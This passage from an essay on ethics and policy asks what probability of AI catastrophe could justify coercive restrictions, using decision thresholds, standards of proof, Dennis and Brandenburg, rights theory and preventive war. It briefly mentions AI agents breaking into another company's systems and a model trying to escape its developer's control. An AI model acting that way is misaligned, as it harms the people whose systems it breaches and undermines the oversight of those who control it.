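Both rules assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which is doubtful when forecasters read the same work. Lohn suggests a kind of averaging for experts who share their evidence. Dempster's rule gives 4.2%, which is lower than either expert's figure, because in this case it works as if both experts had started at 50% and found evidence of safety. That figure would be far too low if they had started at 1% and seen separate warning signs.

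Lohn concedes that the rules can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts may find Belief as hard to estimate as probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint therefore still applies, since someone without good grounds for a probability of 20% has no better grounds for a Belief of 3%. Lohn also notes that great ignorance makes Plausibility high, which might encourage more aggressive policies, so the method does not favour caution about restrictions. A government that must prove the danger would use Belief and a precautionary one would use Plausibility, but the method gives no basis for choosing between these approaches.

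### Useless, or not enough for coercion?

Critics of the estimates sometimes conflate two conclusions. One is that the estimates are useless, so officials should ignore them. The other is that the estimates may guide spending and research but can't justify coercion.

To show that the estimates are useless, a critic would have to show that they contain no information about the risk, or that people who use them decide worse than people who don't. titotal comes close to this view and thinks the figures are more likely to confuse than to enlighten. Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments show that the estimates are rough, but a rough estimate can be better than none. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that anyone who relies on the tournament's figures should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', which would make little sense if none of the figures contained any information. And if the estimates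 were useless, a government couldn't cite them to justify funding safety research either.

The second conclusion allows the estimates some value. It depends on the moral premise that coercion requires a kind of justification that spending does not. It also assumes that contested forecasts can't provide that justification. Narayanan and Kapoor relied on such a contrast in 2025, when they distinguished requiring licences to develop certain AI models from funding defences against AI risks.

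Funding the research through taxes also involves coercion, since the state collects taxes by force. But a tax doesn't forbid anyone's work, whereas a developer who is refused a licence may have to stop. This is a difference of degree, and Narayanan and Kapoor support some milder compulsion, including rules that make developers disclose information and report harmful incidents. The second conclusion is therefore easier to defend as a scale, on which more restrictive measures need better reasons, than as a ban on using forecasts to justify any coercion.

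### Reasons that citizens can accept

The moral premise comes from the principle of public justification, which holds that the state may coerce people only for reasons that every reasonable person among them could accept. John Rawls, its best-known defender, applied a version of it to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he allowed citizens to appeal to the conclusions of science, but only when these were not controversial. Gerald Gaus, a later defender, applied the principle to coercive laws in general and started from a presumption in favour of liberty.

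Rawls was thinking mainly of religious and moral doctrines. A law enforcing Catholic teaching fails his test because a Protestant can reasonably reject its basis. Narayanan and Kapoor extend the idea to factual disputes about the size of a danger, and this extension can be strict or lenient.

Under a strict evidential standard, the state may not coerce anyone if a reasonable person could deny that the danger is serious enough. Informed sceptics about AI would then have a veto. This standard seems too strict, because it would also give a veto to a few competent doctors who doubted, early in an epidemic, that the disease was contagious.

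A more lenient version requires the state to publish its evidence and reasoning so that opponents can check and answer them, even if some remain unconvinced. An estimate of 20% given without evidence or reasoning fails this test. The record of OpenAI's agents breaking into another company's systems could pass it as evidence that companies can lose control of their agents, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction.

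Critics of the principle also ask why only restrictions need justifying. If a government lets a company build something dangerous, the neighbours bear a risk they could reasonably reject. A defender can reply that the company, not the state, imposes that risk. But the state protects the company's property and would arrest neighbours who tried to stop the work themselves, so it is involved in imposing the risk too.

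Even under the strict version, the estimates can support some restrictions. If only the size of the risk is in dispute, the state can justify a restriction to everyone when it is worthwhile on the lowest reasonable estimate. A duty to report dangerous incidents imposes little burden and might be justified at the sceptics' 0.12%, while a ban on publishing research would be much harder to justify at that figure.

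## How sure must one be if only the costs of error count?

Someone who cares only about the costs of mistakes can calculate the lowest estimate of risk at which a restriction is worthwhile.

Let p be the probability that a catastrophe is coming, and assume for now that the restriction would certainly prevent it. A minister who restricts people when no catastrophe was coming has acted wrongly, at a cost of W. If he leaves them alone when one was coming, he has failed to act, at a cost of F. The expected cost of error is (1 − p) × W if he restricts and p × F if he doesn't. Restricting is better when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × W, which is the same as:

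p > W / (W + F)

The decision threshold is the probability of catastrophe above which one should act. It is one half if acting needlessly and failing to act when needed are equally bad, and one fifth if failing to act is four times as bad.

Kaplan proposed this formula for juries in 1968, treating a wrongful conviction as the wrong action and a wrongful acquittal as the failure to act. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on his article, the formula would favour convicting a man the jurors knew was innocent if doing so did more good than harm, perhaps by calming a riot.

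The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, uses this point against the common argument that criminal trials need strong proof because so much is at stake, since high stakes also make it worse to acquit a murderer.

### From Blackstone to the mental hospital

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a probability of guilt of 10 / (10 + 1), or about 91%.

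A jury using the 91% threshold will not necessarily free ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicts, though people often assume it will. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) explains that the number of errors also depends on who comes to trial and how clear the evidence is. Suppose a hundred defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty and ten others are each 10% likely. Applying the threshold correctly, the jury convicts the hundred, of whom about five are innocent, and acquits the ten, of whom about one is guilty. It therefore convicts about five innocent people for each guilty one it frees.

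American law has three main standards of proof, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Under the usual civil standard, a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), the two sides share the risk of error about equally. Under proof beyond reasonable doubt, society takes almost all of that risk. Courts require an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for matters such as fraud and deportation. In a survey of federal judges that Kaplow cites, the average judge put clear and convincing evidence at about 75% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90%. By Kaplan's formula, those figures imply that acting wrongly is three times and nine times as bad, respectively, as failing to act.

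Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. He accepted that he was mentally ill but disputed the prediction that he would probably be dangerous, and he wanted the state to meet the criminal standard of proof. The Supreme Court thought a preponderance of the evidence too weak when a man could lose his liberty, but it rejected the criminal standard and required clear and convincing evidence. It doubted that a state could ever prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone was likely to be dangerous. It also noted that doctors and relatives would have continuing chances to correct a mistaken commitment, and that a seriously ill man gains little from going free untreated.

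Two of these reasons concern the costs of error. The other, that proof would be too hard to get, is more questionable, because a needless confinement is no less harmful when the state finds danger hard to prove.

Kaplow argues that no fixed standard suits decisions about future conduct, such as whether to license a nuclear power plant. He compares them to medical decisions. A vaccination can be worthwhile for someone with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of catching the disease, if the disease is bad enough and the vaccine is cheap and safe. A dangerous experimental treatment may be unwise even for someone with a 90% chance of dying without it. In such cases, requiring a 50% probability would rule out the vaccination and allow the treatment.

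### Thresholds for a catastrophe

If failing to prevent a catastrophe is 10 times as bad as a needless restriction, the restriction is justified once the probability of catastrophe exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. At 100 times, the threshold is about 1%, and at 1,000 times, about 0.1%.

The experts' disagreement matters only if the threshold falls between their estimates. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, the sceptics' estimate was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. If failing to act is less than four times as bad as restricting needlessly, the threshold is above 20% and neither estimate justifies the restriction. If it is more than about 830 times as bad, both estimates do. The minister has to decide whom to believe only if the ratio lies between those figures. The 2022 tournament's medians for an AI catastrophe were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts, and with those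 he has to decide only if the ratio is between about 7 and 46.

The ratio depends partly on values. Suppose a ban would delay new medicines and so cause a million deaths, while a catastrophe would kill 800 million people. If only deaths count, the threshold for the ban is a one in 800 chance of catastrophe. For extinction, with about 8 billion deaths, it is one in 8,000, and it is lower still for someone who also counts the people who would never be born. Two ministers who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about the ban because they differ on which losses count.

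Needless restriction can also do harm other than causing deaths. Kaplow points out that the prospect of legal trouble discourages harmless as well as harmful activity. A researcher who expects a ban on certain AI work might avoid safe projects that an inspector could mistake for the banned kind. A government might also use its new powers against its opponents, and Kaplow thinks this danger can justify a very high standard of proof, even though such a standard makes real offenders harder to catch. Both possibilities raise W and therefore the threshold.

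### If the restriction might not work

A restriction takes away people's freedom whether or not it prevents anything. Suppose it does 1 unit of harm and the catastrophe does 1,001, so that failing to use a restriction that would have worked means a net loss of 1,000. If the restriction has only a one in ten chance of preventing the catastrophe, it prevents 100.1 units of harm on average when the danger is real. It is then worthwhile only if the probability of the danger is above 1 in 100.1, or about 1%, instead of the 0.1% that would apply if the restriction were certain to work. More generally, the minister divides the original threshold by the chance that the restriction works.

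| How much worse it is to fail to act | Threshold if the restriction is certain to work | Threshold if it has a one in ten chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.1% | 91% |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The concerned group's estimate of 20% is above every threshold in the table except 91%. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is above only the 0.1% threshold in the bottom row. If failing to act is 1,000 times as bad, the two groups agree about a restriction that is certain to work but disagree about one that probably won't.

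The restriction might also increase the danger, for example by driving AI research to countries with fewer safeguards. If it prevents a tenth of the danger but adds a twentieth, the net reduction is a twentieth, and the 1% in the bottom row becomes 2%. Doubts about a restriction's effects can therefore matter as much as doubts about the danger.

### The value of waiting

The formula compares only restricting now with never restricting, but a minister can often wait for better evidence. Suppose the minister puts the risk of catastrophe at 2%, the catastrophe would cost 101 units, and a restriction that is certain to prevent it would cost 1. The threshold is about 1%, so restricting now, at a cost of 1, is better than never restricting, which has an expected cost of 2.02.

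Now suppose that research will show within a year whether the danger is real, and that a real danger has a one in ten chance of becoming unstoppable during that year. If the minister waits, he will have to restrict only if the research confirms the danger. His expected cost is 0.02 × (0.1 × 101 + 0.9 × 1), or 0.22, less than a quarter of the cost of acting now. Waiting would remain the better choice until the chance of a real danger becoming unstoppable during the year reached 49%.

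This example assumes perfect research. Real evidence helps only if it could change the decision. If a year of study could move the minister's estimate only to 1.5% or 3%, he would restrict in either case. The forecasters in the 2023 project expected even their best crux to narrow their disagreement only slightly, so a government that waits for the experts to agree about AI may wait a long time.

Waiting can also be irreversible. If a developer is about to publish a powerful AI model for anyone to download, a government that waits a year can't recover the copies. Waiting therefore amounts to allowing publication, so the ordinary threshold applies. But restrictions can be hard to reverse too, since officials rarely give up powers willingly. A law that expires after a year unless the legislature renews it does less harm if it turns out to be a mistake, so it has a lower threshold than a permanent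 one. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in Addington when it considered the chances to correct a mistaken commitment.

### Learned Hand's formula

In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. The trial judge sentenced all but one to five years in prison. Since 1919 the Supreme Court had said that the government could punish speech that created a "clear and present danger" of a serious evil. The First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that this test was awkward for the prosecution, because few if any Communist sympathisers were calling for immediate violence.

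Learned Hand heard the appeal, *United States v. Dennis et al*, and wrote that courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies restricting speech as much as necessary to avoid the danger (Hand, 1950). On this test, the restriction is justified if p × F is greater than W, which is almost the same as Kaplan's formula when p is small. Hand had used a similar test for negligence in 1947, under which a barge owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented multiplied by the probability of that harm.

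Hand deliberately replaced the remoteness of the danger with its improbability. If two disasters are equally probable, he argued, preventing the one due tomorrow while tolerating the one due later is irrational unless we are indifferent to those who come after us. He thought distance in time still mattered because something might stop the danger in the meantime and because guesses about the more distant future are less reliable. Both reasons apply to a forecast of AI catastrophe by 2100.

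In United States v. Dennis (1950), Judge Learned Hand never gave a probability of revolution. He described a disciplined party with thousands of members and close links to foreign Communists, at a time when the Berlin blockade might have led to war, and concluded that the danger was probable enough.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted Hand's rule. He added that the government need not wait "until the catalyst is added" and that the probability of a successful revolution was not the test, because even a hopeless attempt would do great damage. An attempt is more probable than a successful revolution, but also much less harmful. A court will therefore overstate the danger if it combines the probability of an attempt with the harm of a successful revolution.

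Justice Robert Jackson voted to uphold the convictions but thought judges could not apply the rule. They would have to predict how well Communist propaganda would work and how fast the government might decay, which baffled even experienced politicians, and their answers would merely reflect their political opinions. In dissent, Justice William O. Douglas objected that the trial record contained no evidence of the party's strength. He thought it was powerless in America, and he wanted "plain and objective proof" that the danger was imminent. He quoted an earlier opinion in which Louis Brandeis wrote that if there is time to expose falsehoods through discussion, the remedy is more speech. This is also an argument for waiting, since public debate might remove the danger without restricting freedom.

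### From a calculation to a rule about imminence

Eighteen years later, in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader found guilty under an Ohio law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The Court held that a state may forbid advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Under this test, nothing can make up for a low probability or a distant date, whereas Hand's rule allowed a grave enough evil to do so.

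A rule like this can look irrational to someone who weighs only costs, because it forbids the state to act on some dangers whose expected harm is very large. Masur (2007) defends it in *Probability Thresholds*, arguing that judges tend to overestimate threats from speech. The government knows more than the court about the threat it describes, and people exaggerate unlikely dangers that are vivid and frightening. Sunstein (2002) similarly argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a risk arouses strong emotion, even a large change in its probability hardly affects people's concern. If judges would treat a one in ten thousand chance of revolution much like a one in ten chance, they may make fewer serious mistakes by ignoring all low probabilities than by trying to weigh them.

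The sceptic in the 2023 project who wanted the same policy for a 1% risk as for a 25% risk could be an example of what Sunstein describes. But the sceptic's reasoning could also be sound, since the same action is justified at either probability if the threshold for acting is below 1%.

Masur's argument is harder to apply to a catastrophe from AI. If the Court wrongly protects a speaker, the police can usually still arrest the people who act on his words, but nobody can correct a mistake that leads to extinction. Brandenburg's case also concerned advocacy of lawbreaking, so it doesn't settle whether a state may forbid the publication of technical research.

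### Precaution and tiny probabilities

In the 2000s Sunstein proposed a precautionary principle for catastrophic harms, under which a government may take special precautions even if it can't reliably estimate the probability of catastrophe. It must also consider what the precautions would cost and what new risks they would create. He thought it could be worth paying now to keep the option of preventing an irreversible harm later. A register of the largest AI projects, for example, wouldn't stop any work, but a government could use it to find projects it later had to stop.

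The principle doesn't require a government to avoid the worst case regardless of the consequences. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* discusses risks whose probabilities nobody can estimate, which may include some from AI. It warns that eliminating the worst outcome in such cases may be very costly, create uncertain risks of its own or destroy the chance of a "miracle". For example, a ban that removed a small risk of extinction might also remove a small chance of curing most diseases.

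A more basic objection applies to any rule that multiplies probabilities by harms. As F grows, the threshold W / (W + F) approaches zero, so anyone who describes a large enough disaster can justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". An unarmed stranger demands a man's wallet and threatens to use magic to kill a quadrillion people if he refuses. The man thinks the story is almost certainly false, but if he gives it even a one in a trillion chance, the expected toll is a thousand deaths. If that doesn't persuade him, the stranger can name a larger number. A censor could defend banning any book in the same way.

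The philosopher Richard Chappell is inclined to think that the probability that such a threat is true should fall in proportion to its size. If threatening a thousand times as many deaths makes the story a thousand times less believable, the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. He finds the enormous stakes of existential risk much more credible than the mugger's. Another answer is that tiny probabilities usually exist on both sides. Handing over the wallet might conceivably cause the disaster, and banning the book might suppress the idea that would have saved everyone. Without evidence about which is more likely, these possibilities give no reason to act either way.

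The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is about one in 830, which is far above the mugger's odds and slightly above the risk at which Kaplow thinks a vaccination can be worthwhile. But calling a probability "nontrivial" does not support it. The blog Reflective Altruism criticises people who defend strong claims about the future this way, and argues that the claims need evidence first. The objection also applies again when a government considers a single measure. If AI has a 0.12% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, forbidding one research paper might reduce that chance by one part in a million, saving an expected ten of the 8 billion people now alive. Nobody could measure an effect that small or be sure that the ban didn't increase the risk instead.

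A government could avoid such calculations by ignoring every probability below some minimum, as the imminence test does for speech, but small risks add up. If a thousand AI projects each had an independent one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5%. A minimum of one in a thousand, applied to each project separately, would let all of them go ahead.

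## Do rights demand more proof than the costs of error do?

Kaplan's formula and Hand's rule treat the loss of a right like any other loss. People who believe in rights usually think violating one is worse than the harm it causes, which is why Brink's surgeon may not kill one patient to save two. If they are correct, a state may also need better evidence before it violates a right.

### Where a right gives way

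Suppose a hidden nuclear device will kill many people unless an official tortures an innocent man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* uses this case to explain threshold deontology, whose defenders include the legal philosopher Michael Moore. On this view, if the threshold lies between two lives and a thousand, the official may torture the man to save a thousand people but not to save two. An absolutist would forbid the torture whatever the number, in keeping with the saying "do justice though the world perish", which Immanuel Kant endorsed.

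In the simplest version of the view, one fixed level of disaster overrides every right. In the sliding-scale version, a more serious wrong needs a greater disaster to justify it. A ban on publishing research wrongs people far less than torture does, so on the sliding scale a much smaller disaster would justify it.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that nobody can explain why the threshold for permitting torture should be a thousand lives saved and not nine hundred or two thousand. Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, says Alexander's basic worry is that thresholds are alien additions that rescue deontology from counterexamples but have nothing to do with the rest of the theory. A defender can reply that many real boundaries are vague, and that people don't doubt heaps of sand exist even though they can't say how many grains make one.

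Another of Alexander's difficulties remains. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives and the bomb threatens 999 people. The official may not torture the man. But if the official drags one more person into the danger zone, he apparently may torture the man, and he will then save all thousand people, including the one he endangered.

The sliding-scale version may also be a kind of consequentialism, the view that only results matter, because it seems to give the same verdicts as a theory that adds up good and bad results but gives extra weight to harm one does oneself. This would bother a philosopher more than a minister, who could then fit rights into Kaplan's formula by counting a needless restriction as worse. If failing to act is 1,000 times as bad as restricting needlessly, the decision threshold is about 0.1%. If violating rights makes the needless restriction ten times worse, the threshold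 rises to about 1%, and if it makes it a hundred times worse, to about 9%.

### The skiers and the jury

The official in the torture case knows that the bomb is real and that the man is innocent, but real officials may be unsure of both. Philosophers have mostly discussed doubt about whether the victim is innocent. With AI, the main doubt is whether the threat is real, but the two kinds of doubt raise similar problems.

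Frank Jackson and Michael Smith illustrated the problem in 2006 with a skier who is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him. Suppose it is right to kill a murderer to save his victims, but always wrong to kill someone who endangers them by accident. Nobody else on the mountain knows whether the skier is starting the avalanche on purpose.

If an absolutist forbids shooting whenever there is any chance that the skier is innocent, the same principle would stop her from driving a friend to the airport, because she might kill a pedestrian. If she forbids shooting only when the skier is certainly innocent, the prohibition will almost never apply. As a compromise, she could allow the shot when the chance that he is innocent is below some limit, such as 5%.

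Jackson and Smith then add a second skier, who threatens ten other people. If each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, the limit allows each shot on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the limit seems to forbid shooting both. The absolutist could judge each shot separately. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out, a marksman would then be allowed to kill both skiers with two bullets but not with one.

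Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, finds the same difficulty in criminal justice. Suppose that it is always wrong to punish someone known to be innocent, and that nobody may run more than a certain risk of punishing the innocent. Even if courts convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of that limit, their combined risk over millions of trials would almost certainly exceed it. If the limit applied to each juror's own record instead, a juror who had already convicted one defendant despite some doubt would need stronger proof to convict the next.

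Requiring a minimum probability of disaster creates the reverse puzzle, because small risks add up. If a state may restrict rights only to prevent a disaster that is more likely than not, it cannot restrict them to prevent any one of ten independent disasters that each have a 10% chance of happening. But it could apparently pass a single law restricting rights to prevent all ten, since the chance that at least one will happen is about 65%.

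### Attempts to repair the limit

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, answer that permissibility depends on what each individual can object to. Each skier can object only to the 4% chance that the shot at him wrongs him. Neither skier bears the combined 7.8% chance that at least one shot wrongs its target, so they conclude that the marksman may shoot both.

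Huemer gives an example of where this reasoning can lead. A soldier can end a just war in two ways, either of which would save many more lives than it takes. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. If nobody may face more than a 10% risk of having their rights violated, the soldier must choose the missile, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10%.

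Patrick Hawley proposed that the marksman first discard every option with too high a risk of a rights violation, such as shooting both skiers, and then choose the best of the rest. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, objects that the first step may rule out every option. Suppose drug A has a 90% chance of curing each of thirty patients and a 10% chance of harming them, and drug B has the opposite odds. A doctor who may not run more than a 95% risk of harming someone can't give all thirty patients drug A, because the chance that it will harm at least one is about 96%. Every other combination of the drugs carries a higher risk. Yet drug A is plainly the right choice for each patient.

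Seth Lazar believes in rights but rejects fixed standards of proof. *In dubious battle* (Lazar 2018) argues that a standard like proof beyond reasonable doubt faces insurmountable obstacles as a rule about killing, and that decision theory, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability as Kaplan's formula does, is more promising. *Duty and Doubt* explains that the values decision theory assigns need only measure how strongly reasons support an outcome, so they can include the special wrongness of violating a right. Lazar rejects the common argument for decision theory that it gives the best results in the long run, because rights sometimes forbid what would give the best results.

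Even an absolute right can fit this scheme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which saving lives can never count for more than 100, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts for minus 1,000. Killing someone who is certainly innocent is then always wrong, but running a risk of up to 10% of killing an innocent person can be right. The drawback of the cap is that if saving a million people already counts for nearly 100, saving all eight billion can count for hardly any more.

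Huemer's own solution sets no ceiling on the acceptable risk of violating a right. It assigns a weight of p × W to a probability p of violating a right, where W is the weight of certainly violating it. This removes the puzzle of the skiers, since shooting both carries twice the moral risk of shooting one and saves twice as many people. The drawback is that enough good can outweigh any right, though threshold deontologists already accept this.

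In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney gives a chain of cases that pushes absolutists in the same direction. Suppose a woman may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then she may presumably do so a thousand times in her life, with different people each time, or do it all at once by pressing one button. It should make no difference if the risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people are sure to die, or if she knows their names. But then she may kill ten innocent people to save 10,000. An absolutist has to say which of these seemingly small steps is wrong.

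### Expected deaths or a probable disaster

Suppose a threat to a million lives is large enough to justify overriding a right. One forecaster puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 0.38%, as the median superforecaster did in 2022, and another puts it at 10%. May the state restrict AI research?

If the state may act on expected deaths, either forecast gives it enough reason to do so. The first implies about 30 million expected deaths (0.38% of eight billion people), and the second implies 800 million. But if the state must first establish that the catastrophe is more likely than not, both forecasts are far too low. Under either standard, the state can decide without knowing which forecaster is right.

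Their disagreement decides the outcome under some requirements between these two. For example, a state might count only the deaths that the restriction would prevent, which is a fairer measure of what violating the right would achieve, or it might require a minimum probability, such as 1%.

| What the state must show | Forecast of 0.38% | Forecast of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A million expected deaths from the danger | Yes (30 million) | Yes (800 million) |
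| A million prevented, if the restriction removes a hundredth of the risk | No (304,000) | Yes (8 million) |
| A million prevented, if it removes a thousandth of the risk | No (30,400) | No (800,000) |
| At least a 1% chance of extinction | No | Yes |
| Extinction more likely than not | No | No |

A state might also have to prove the size of the risk to a high standard. Shaw (2024), in *Expanding The Scope of The Epistemic Argument to Cover Nonpunitive Incapacitation*, argues that if a state must be almost certain that punishment is justified, the same applies to any severe coercion. The harm itself can be much less certain, because even a fairly low risk of a terrible harm can justify coercion. If pressing a button had a 10% chance of destroying the world, Shaw thinks the case for forcibly stopping people from pressing it would be beyond reasonable doubt.

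In Shaw's example, everyone knows that the risk is 10%. But a minister who thinks the two AI forecasters are equally likely to be right is only 50% sure that the risk is above 1%. If he has to be 95% sure, he can't act unless he finds good reasons to dismiss the low forecast. The disagreement between the forecasts then matters more than their average.

Both extreme readings have implausible results. Torturing a man for a one in a million chance of saving a billion people has the same expected benefit as torturing him to save a thousand people for certain. Many people who would accept the second would refuse the first, because the man would almost certainly suffer for nothing. On the other hand, if a state had to show that disaster was more likely than not, it couldn't take Shaw's button away even if the chance of disaster were 49%.

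A principled argument supports a limit of 50%, but it doesn't extend to catastrophes. Tarsney imagines a man with a ticket to a big game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Suppose keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any disappointment. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, he should paint, because painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some.

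By the same reasoning, if a restriction wrongs people unless a catastrophe is coming, the state may impose it only when the catastrophe is more likely than not. But the reasoning assumes that nothing could be worse than the wrong itself. That assumption is plausible when the alternative is missing a game, but threshold deontologists reject it when the alternative is everyone's death.

A needless restriction is worse when it violates a right, so overriding rights seems to require more proof than a calculation that ignores them would. It doesn't seem to require a probability above one half. On a sliding scale, the extra proof required depends on the restriction. Inspecting a company's computers should require a much lower probability than imprisoning its staff.

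### The rights of people at risk

The people whom AI might kill also have rights. Someone who thinks an act is wrong if it has more than a 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person could apply that limit to developers. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is well above that limit. If developers have no right to impose such a risk, a state that stops them isn't overriding a right.

This argument has the same weakness as the other limits. The 0.38% covers all AI activity until 2100, and each project might fall below the limit even if together they exceed it. A strict limit would also forbid most of modern life. Any government that allows a slightly polluting technology exposes millions of people to small risks, and some of them will almost certainly die.

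The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a different test, under which people may expose someone to a risk only if society shares out risks and benefits fairly and she gains from that arrangement herself. Driving may pass, since most people both face the danger and benefit from the roads. Whether AI development passes depends on who shares in its benefits as well as on the size of the risk. Under this test, developers as well as the state bear a burden of proof.

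### Why a high probability may not be enough

If a rodeo organiser issued 499 tickets but a thousand people attended, he could sue a man in the crowd and show a probability of 0.501 that the man hadn't paid. A higher probability wouldn't make the case much fairer. If the organiser had issued only ten tickets, the probability would be 0.99, but the man could still complain that there was no evidence about him in particular.

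Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), argued that evidence against a person must have a suitable causal connection to what he did. If a witness saw him climb the fence, his climbing caused her to see it, but the ticket count has no such connection to him.

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher ask what the evidence against a man accused of gatecrashing would have been if he were innocent. A witness would probably not have accused him, but the crowd would still have been far larger than the number of tickets sold. They think this difference matters in law chiefly because of incentives. If courts punished people on attendance figures alone, buying a ticket would hardly protect anyone.

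Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018), asks whether a mistake would need explaining. If the witness is wrong, something must explain the error, such as bad light or a grudge. No such explanation is needed if the man turns out to be one of the few who paid. Philosophers disagree about risk along similar lines. Mace and O'Sullivan, in *Reverse-Engineering Risk*, distinguish three accounts of risk, based on how probable a bad event is, how easily it could happen and how normal it would be. They note that each explains some cases better than the others.

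Requirements like these are better suited to assigning blame than to preventing harm. A health officer may keep a woman at home because most people with her exposure to measles fall ill, without accusing her of anything. If she stays well, that needs no special explanation. If someone pulls the trigger of a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and it doesn't fire, that needs no special explanation either, but it was still right to try to take the gun away.

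The objection applies again when the danger depends on what a particular person will choose to do. Detaining a man because 60% of men with his background commit violent crimes treats him as if he couldn't choose otherwise. Shaw also points out that preventive detention may last for decades and carries a stigma even if the authorities don't intend it. She thinks a measure's severity is one of the main factors in how much justification it needs, whether or not anyone calls it punishment.

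A government that required every developer of very large AI models to have a licence would not be accusing anyone. Searching one researcher's computer because she resembles people who have broken the licensing rule would be much more like suing the spectator at the rodeo.

The test that Enoch and his colleagues propose is also useful for judging AI forecasts. Would the same people give the same estimates if advanced AI were safe? Many might, to the extent that their estimates reflect who chose to enter the field or what their colleagues believe. An experiment in which a model tries to escape its developer's control is better evidence by this test, because a safe model would be less likely to try.

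### Supreme emergency

Modern debate about the ethics of war began with Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). According to Lazar's *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory* (2017), Walzer holds that soldiers may target only other soldiers, except in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he borrows from Winston Churchill.

Walzer thinks a danger must pass two tests before a state may deliberately kill civilians to avert it. It must be close, and it must be grave in an exceptional way, as the triumph of Nazism would have been. An ordinary defeat may be close without being grave enough. His example is Britain in 1940 and 1941, when a Nazi victory seemed close and bombers were almost the only means of striking at Germany, but were too inaccurate to hit much besides cities. Walzer thinks the emergency was over by about the middle of 1942, so the later bombing, which caused most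 of the civilian deaths, had no such excuse.

Walzer admits that a leader in this position has to wager. The bombing would certainly kill innocent people, but nobody could be sure that Germany would win without it or that it would stop Germany from winning. Even after a victory, the leader couldn't know that the killing had been necessary. Walzer therefore doesn't ask for proof that the catastrophe will happen. He also thinks that a leader who wagers rightly has still violated people's rights and bears guilt for it.

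"Close" can mean soon or likely, and a harm can be one without the other. Like Hand, some philosophers treat closeness as little more than a rough sign of probability. Others give it a moral importance of its own, because someone who may attack in the future hasn't yet done anything to lose his protection. A developer who may one day build a dangerous system could say the same. But if that system would be impossible to stop once built, the last chance to prevent the harm may come long before it occurs.

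Walzer's exception covers the deliberate killing of civilians, which is much worse than anything governments are likely to do to AI developers. If more serious rights violations require stronger justification, a state wouldn't need a supreme emergency to make laboratories get licenses, though it might need one to imprison researchers who had broken no law.

### Preventive war

In 2002 the United States government claimed the right to attack hostile states before they posed an imminent threat. The following year it invaded Iraq, mainly on the ground that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors later found no stockpiles.

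In *Preventive War* (2004), David Luban accepts that a distant threat can justify war if it is probable enough, but he rejects a general rule that allows preventive war. Under such a rule, two rivals that feared each other would both be allowed to strike first, and each would know the other was, which would make war more likely. Luban would allow preventive war only against states that combine militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of violence and a growing ability to do serious harm. Outsiders can observe most of these signs, so it would be harder for a government to start a war based on its own fears.

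Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), rely more on institutions. Their rules would allow a state to use force before a threat was imminent, but the state would first have to present its evidence to other states. An impartial body would later investigate whether its claims had been true, and the state would face penalties if they were false. Leaders would therefore have a reason to be honest about weak evidence.

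A government could adopt a similar scheme for AI. A government that closed a laboratory would have to show its evidence to an independent panel, and compensate the owners if the system turned out to lack the abilities the government had described. The panel could check those abilities much more easily than a forecast of catastrophe, because if no catastrophe followed, the government and the owners could still disagree about whether the closure had prevented one.

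### False alarms and true ones

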